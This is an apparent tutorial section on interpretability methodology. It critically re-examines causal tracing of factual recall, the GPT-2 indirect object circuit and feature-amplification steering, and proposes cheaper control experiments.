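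The theorem doesn't guarantee that a function learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so held-out tests are still worthwhile. But they aren't enough, because the accuracies on random models were also measured on held-out test sets. A more direct control is to repeat the whole search, with the same kind of function and the same amount of training, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the accuracy is almost as high there, the original accuracy is weak evidence about what the trained network learned. Researchers who use plain rotations need this control too, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights using only DAS.

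## Judge published findings

The same checks can be applied to published results. Three well-known cases each involve a different kind of unnatural state: noisy inputs, averaged activations and amplified features. In each case, the response claim and the natural-mechanism claim need to be judged separately.

### Factual recall in middle MLP layers

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model can answer "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in GPT-2 XL this knowledge enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising:

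1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input), and run the model again. The noise has three times the standard deviation of natural embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation. Measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

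Across 1,000 facts the model completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy run. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points at layer 15 of 48. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLPs recovered 6.6 points and the best window of attention layers recovered 1.6.

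In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at a token while holding the MLPs there at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The restored information seems to need processing by the middle MLPs before it can affect the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

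The support problem is unusual here because later layers combine one natural activation, the restored one, with many others computed from a noisy embedding. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so its input at a given position can take only about 50,000 values, and a noisy embedding is practically never one of them. Noisy embeddings are also far too spread out, since adding noise with three times the natural standard deviation multiplies the variance by about 1 + 9 = 10.

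Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise and noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. The effects were weaker but still traceable, so the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise. But the noised embeddings are still out of support, because adding noise with the natural covariance doubles the variance, and the sum is not a token's embedding.

### The same test without noise

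Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with real subjects in place of noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and restored five MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with the other subject's name. Across different window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise.

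One possible reason is that noise makes the model compute in an unnatural way. Zhang and Nanda looked for evidence of this in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When they added noise to the repeated name, the correct name got 0.26 and the other name 0.21. This split is weaker evidence of unnatural computation than it looks, because a model that merely lacked information about which name was repeated might also divide its attention.

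Their next result is harder to explain as a loss of information. They restored the S-inhibition heads, whose output normally steers the name movers away from one of the names. This recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise apparently also disturbed the name movers by some other route. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a different task and a smaller model than the factual recall finding.

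The two methods also measure different effects. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark, while noise removes much of it. An MLP that recognises landmarks could therefore matter a lot under noise and very little under replacement, without any unnatural computation. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory. They also found that replacement gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J.

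The ten-layer windows also make the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring those layers together had 1.40 to 1.75 times the summed effect, depending on the window. A peak at layer 17 in such a plot therefore reflects the joint effect of a group of layers, each of which may have little effect on its own.

The claim about the subject's last token depends partly on the score. The table compares the total MLP effect at that token with the total at the tokens in the middle of the subject.

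| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Replacement weakens the case for a particular group of layers but strengthens the case for the last token. Meng and colleagues acknowledge exceptions for individual facts. For "Mitsubishi Electric", for example, "Mitsubishi" mattered rather than "Electric".

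Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant, which gave sharper results than noise. At the prompt's last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 together recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which may play no part, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. These sharper results don't show that the constant is a more natural input than noise. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each component so that restoring the component would work as well as possible, and such a constant need not match the embedding of any real token.

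Researchers still use the original noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it, at three standard deviations, to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. The paper selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against chance findings, but an effect created by the noise would appear in both sets. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses noise to trace facts in models that fill in masked tokens, and finds recall spread over more layers and positions than in ordinary language models. One would want to know whether the noise disrupts both kinds of model equally before attributing this to a difference in mechanism.

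### Editing a fact does not locate it

Meng and colleagues supported their claim with ROME, their editing method, which could make GPT-2 XL give a new answer about a fact, including on rephrased prompts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing effects predict edit success, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. ROME and a related method usually make their edits in layers 4 to 9. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside those layers, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect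 raised this to 94.8%.

Those last figures overstate the point somewhat, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, even though much of the variation remained unexplained. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the editing goal most like causal tracing.

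Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question, about where the model carries factual information during a run, and do not conclude that it is invalid. They think an edit elsewhere can override this information. This fits the finding by Makelov and colleagues that an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

The response claim about factual recall therefore holds. When noise corrupts the subject tokens, restoring a window of middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token recovers much of the correct answer's probability. Meng and colleagues saw similar patterns in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the layers with the largest effect differed.

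The claim about the natural mechanism needs to be weaker than the original. Middle MLPs probably contribute to recalling facts, and the best evidence is the experiment that froze them. But the sharp concentration in those layers depends heavily on the noise and the windows, and successful edits don't confirm it.

A test that needs little compute would move the unnatural part of the experiment elsewhere. The researcher would run the model on a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower and replace the outputs of five or ten middle MLPs at the subject's last token with their outputs for the Colosseum. The rest of the computation would start from a real prompt. Makelov and colleagues made a similar swap in single MLPs and found a negligible effect, but the effect of swapping a whole window is still an open question.

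### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences in three steps: it detects which name appears twice, steers attention away from that name, and copies the other one. Their circuit has 26 heads, each included only at certain token positions, and covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every pair outside it and left the MLPs alone. The replacement values were means over the ABC distribution, a different set of prompts that uses the same templates with three unrelated names. A mean over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats one. They also averaged each template separately, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. The circuit alone produced an average logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56,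 which they describe as 87% of the model's performance.

This establishes that the circuit's heads supply most of the information that distinguishes an IOI sentence from an ABC sentence, as long as the MLPs work normally and the other heads output their averages. It doesn't establish that the 26 heads could do the task by themselves. The test state is also strange because it combines 26 heads that still respond to a particular sentence with averages that may not occur on any prompt, and these averages make up nearly 99% of the head outputs.

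Wang and colleagues knew that a high score was not enough, because a smaller circuit scored better than their full one. The smaller circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct answer's logit, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. They therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still performed alike. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps as large as 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference, so components outside the circuit can evidently perform much of its function.

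Some of Wang and colleagues' best evidence involves no overwriting. On ordinary IOI sentences, the name movers attend mostly to the correct name. The team also used the weights to calculate what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then tested a prediction from the circuit. A model that detects repetition should struggle if the correct name also appears twice, so they added a sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives her some milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time on these passages, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The network computed every activation itself, so overlap at an intervention site isn't a concern. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have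 thought of these sentences without the circuit. The result therefore supports the three-step algorithm more than it supports the role of any particular head.

### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recomputed the circuit's score with small changes to the method. The score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

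- Ablating individual connections between components, and not whole components, raised the score substantially. With the circuit's specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Replacing means with resampled activations lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, without regard to the positions in the circuit, also lowered it.
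- Computing the means over more ABC prompts raised it.

Miller and colleagues find the result above 100% especially worrying, because connections at specific positions match the original hypothesis most closely.

A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real data.

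Across individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so they matter little. The wide middle range is a more serious problem for a natural-mechanism claim, because a circuit can look accurate on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

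Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher chooses an ablation. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves these unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing removes them, so it seems essential. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model only because the answer key assumed zeroing while the searches used resampling. When the key also assumed resampling, all three methods matched it perfectly.

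Both answers are correct as response claims. The natural-mechanism question is whether the network uses the connection. The program shows that it does use the positions, even though they never vary. Resampling can only detect the use of information that differs between inputs.

Li and Janson found that the choice of ablation also affects how the hand-built IOI circuit compares with other circuits. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-built one. With means, resampled values or counterfactual values, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-built circuit arguably contains the important components. Citing the same result as evidence for the circuit would therefore be circular.

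### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Researchers have also tested whether circuits stay the same when the data or settings change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on single prompts. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With fast gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

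They then ran automated searches on three models and three tasks, including IOI, and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they resampled the prompts at random from the same data set, the index averaged 0.56. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Surprisingly, the index was higher when they generated new prompts (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 under random resampling.

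Changing the search settings had larger effects. For IOI in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one setting produced a circuit whose index with the median circuit was only 0.07. But all seven circuits compared disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence against the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Méloux and colleagues did not test that circuit, but they argue, reasonably, that hand-built circuits also need a stability check, because any method has to average variable effects and then apply a cut-off.

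Some of the instability comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that, on IOI and other tasks, finds circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from a standard method, and about as faithful. It also reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, which may matter more for the IOI finding than the sampling noise. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so their 26 heads could combine several circuits, each using only some of the heads.

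The name movers themselves have held up well. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the two names in the opening clause, they found all three name movers with nearly every combination of corruption method and score. They missed most of them when they corrupted only the repeated name at its second appearance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects in this circuit, which show that a head's measured importance still depends on the state of the other heads.

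The response claim is therefore correct for the original method, in that keeping these 26 heads and replacing the others with ABC means preserves 87% of the average logit difference. Anyone quoting the 87% should also state the method. The natural-mechanism claim is only partly supported. Attention patterns, weights, several kinds of patching and results on new sentences all support the roles of the main heads, but the claim that the circuit is complete failed the paper's own test.

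It would take little computation to repeat the test for each template, using activations from a matched ABC prompt and reporting the spread across prompts. If the same heads did well on every template, the case for a single circuit would be much stronger.

### Amplified features and steering

The third case is an argument found in many papers. A researcher finds a direction, or a sparse autoencoder feature, that seems to represent a concept. The researcher multiplies its value, or adds a vector along it, and the model's output changes as expected for that concept. The researcher concludes that the model uses it to represent the concept. Grant and colleagues point to experiments by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), some of which multiplied feature values by up to 15.

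Whether a large multiplier pushes a feature outside its natural range depends on the feature's original value. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 10 on real text. Multiplying 0.5 by 15 gives 7.5, which is within the range, but multiplying 4 by 15 gives 60, which is six times the maximum. If a paper reports only the multiplier, readers can't tell these cases apart. Even 7.5 may be unnatural in context, for example if the feature represents a city and the prompt is about algebra.

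Large values also have a side effect, because LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before each layer. As a constructed example, suppose the stream has a length of 50 and the feature contributes 4 along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Multiplying this contribution by 15 makes it 60, and the stream's length becomes

√(50² − 4² + 60²) = 78

LayerNorm now divides by roughly 78 instead of 50, so the rest of the stream reaches the next layer at 64% of its usual strength. The experimenter meant to amplify one concept but also weakened all the other information about the prompt, and either change might alter the output.

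Grant and colleagues cite the multiplier of 15 as a reason for concern. They measured divergence for three other methods but did not test whether the amplified states were unnatural or whether the conclusions depended on them, so their remark is not a refutation.

Plotting the effect against the strength is the most informative check. Suppose that a feature reaches its natural maximum at 2.5 times its current value, and that the model mentions the concept this often:

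| Multiplier | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that mention the concept | 2% | 3% | 6% | 55% | 90% |

These invented figures support the response claim that a multiplier of 15 makes the model mention the concept. They barely support the claim that the feature has this effect on real inputs, because the rate rises by only one point between the two settings within the natural range.

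Turning a feature down may be a better test of whether the model normally uses it. Sparse autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, so zero is an ordinary value for them, but not for the output of an attention head. If the model relies on a feature, setting it to zero on a prompt where it is active should weaken the behaviour. The resulting activations may still be unnatural in context, and other features may carry the same information, so a null result would not be conclusive.

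Comparing the feature with a random direction of the same length is a sensible but weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any particular direction. It therefore moves the activation very little along the direction that matters for the behaviour, and almost any meaningful feature could have a larger effect. A harder control is to amplify other features to the same multiple of their natural maximum. For a steering vector computed from labelled examples, the researcher can shuffle the labels, recompute the vector and compare the two.

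Researchers can also cap the intervention's strength, as Vogels and colleagues do. A cap makes results easier to defend, but in Liu and Chen's tests, interventions close to natural states could still trigger planted pathways. A researcher who amplifies a feature should therefore check the later layers too.

Hase and colleagues' criticism of editing experiments also applies to amplification. They observe that many studies test a claim about where a concept is located by manipulating that location and checking that the behaviour changes. Such a test does not show whether stronger evidence for the location goes with a stronger effect, whether the location is necessary, or whether the same change would work just as well elsewhere.

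Amplification therefore supports a response claim about control, but only for the prompts and strengths tested. The natural-mechanism claim remains undecided until experiments show that changing the feature within its natural range has an effect, preferably in both directions.

### Verdicts and the cheapest next experiment

| | Factual recall in middle MLPs | Indirect object circuit | Amplified features |
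|---|---|---|---|
| Response claim | Supported for prompts with a noisy subject | Supported for ablation with ABC means | Supported at the strengths and on the prompts tested |
| Natural-mechanism claim | The MLPs probably contribute; sharp concentration is doubtful | The main heads' roles are well supported; the circuit is incomplete | Undecided from amplification alone |
| Checks passed | Other shapes of noise; other models | Attention and weights; several corruptions for the name movers; a prediction about new sentences | The output changes as the label predicts |
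| Checks failed | The clear peak mostly disappears with real subjects; tracing barely predicts edit success | The search for the worst completeness gaps; stability of the score across ablation methods | None established by the multiplier alone |
| Checks still needed | Swaps of MLP windows in a clean run; clamping of later neurons | Separate tests for each template; clamping of later neurons during the ablation | Comparison with the feature's natural maximum; clamping of later neurons |
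| Cheapest experiment | Swap a window of middle MLP outputs between two landmarks in a clean run | Repeat the 87% test for each template with matched ABC activations | Plot the effect from zero to the natural maximum, with other features as controls |
| Result that would change the verdict | A large effect confined to the middle layers would make concentration credible | High scores for the same heads on every template would support a single circuit | A clear effect within the natural range would support natural use |
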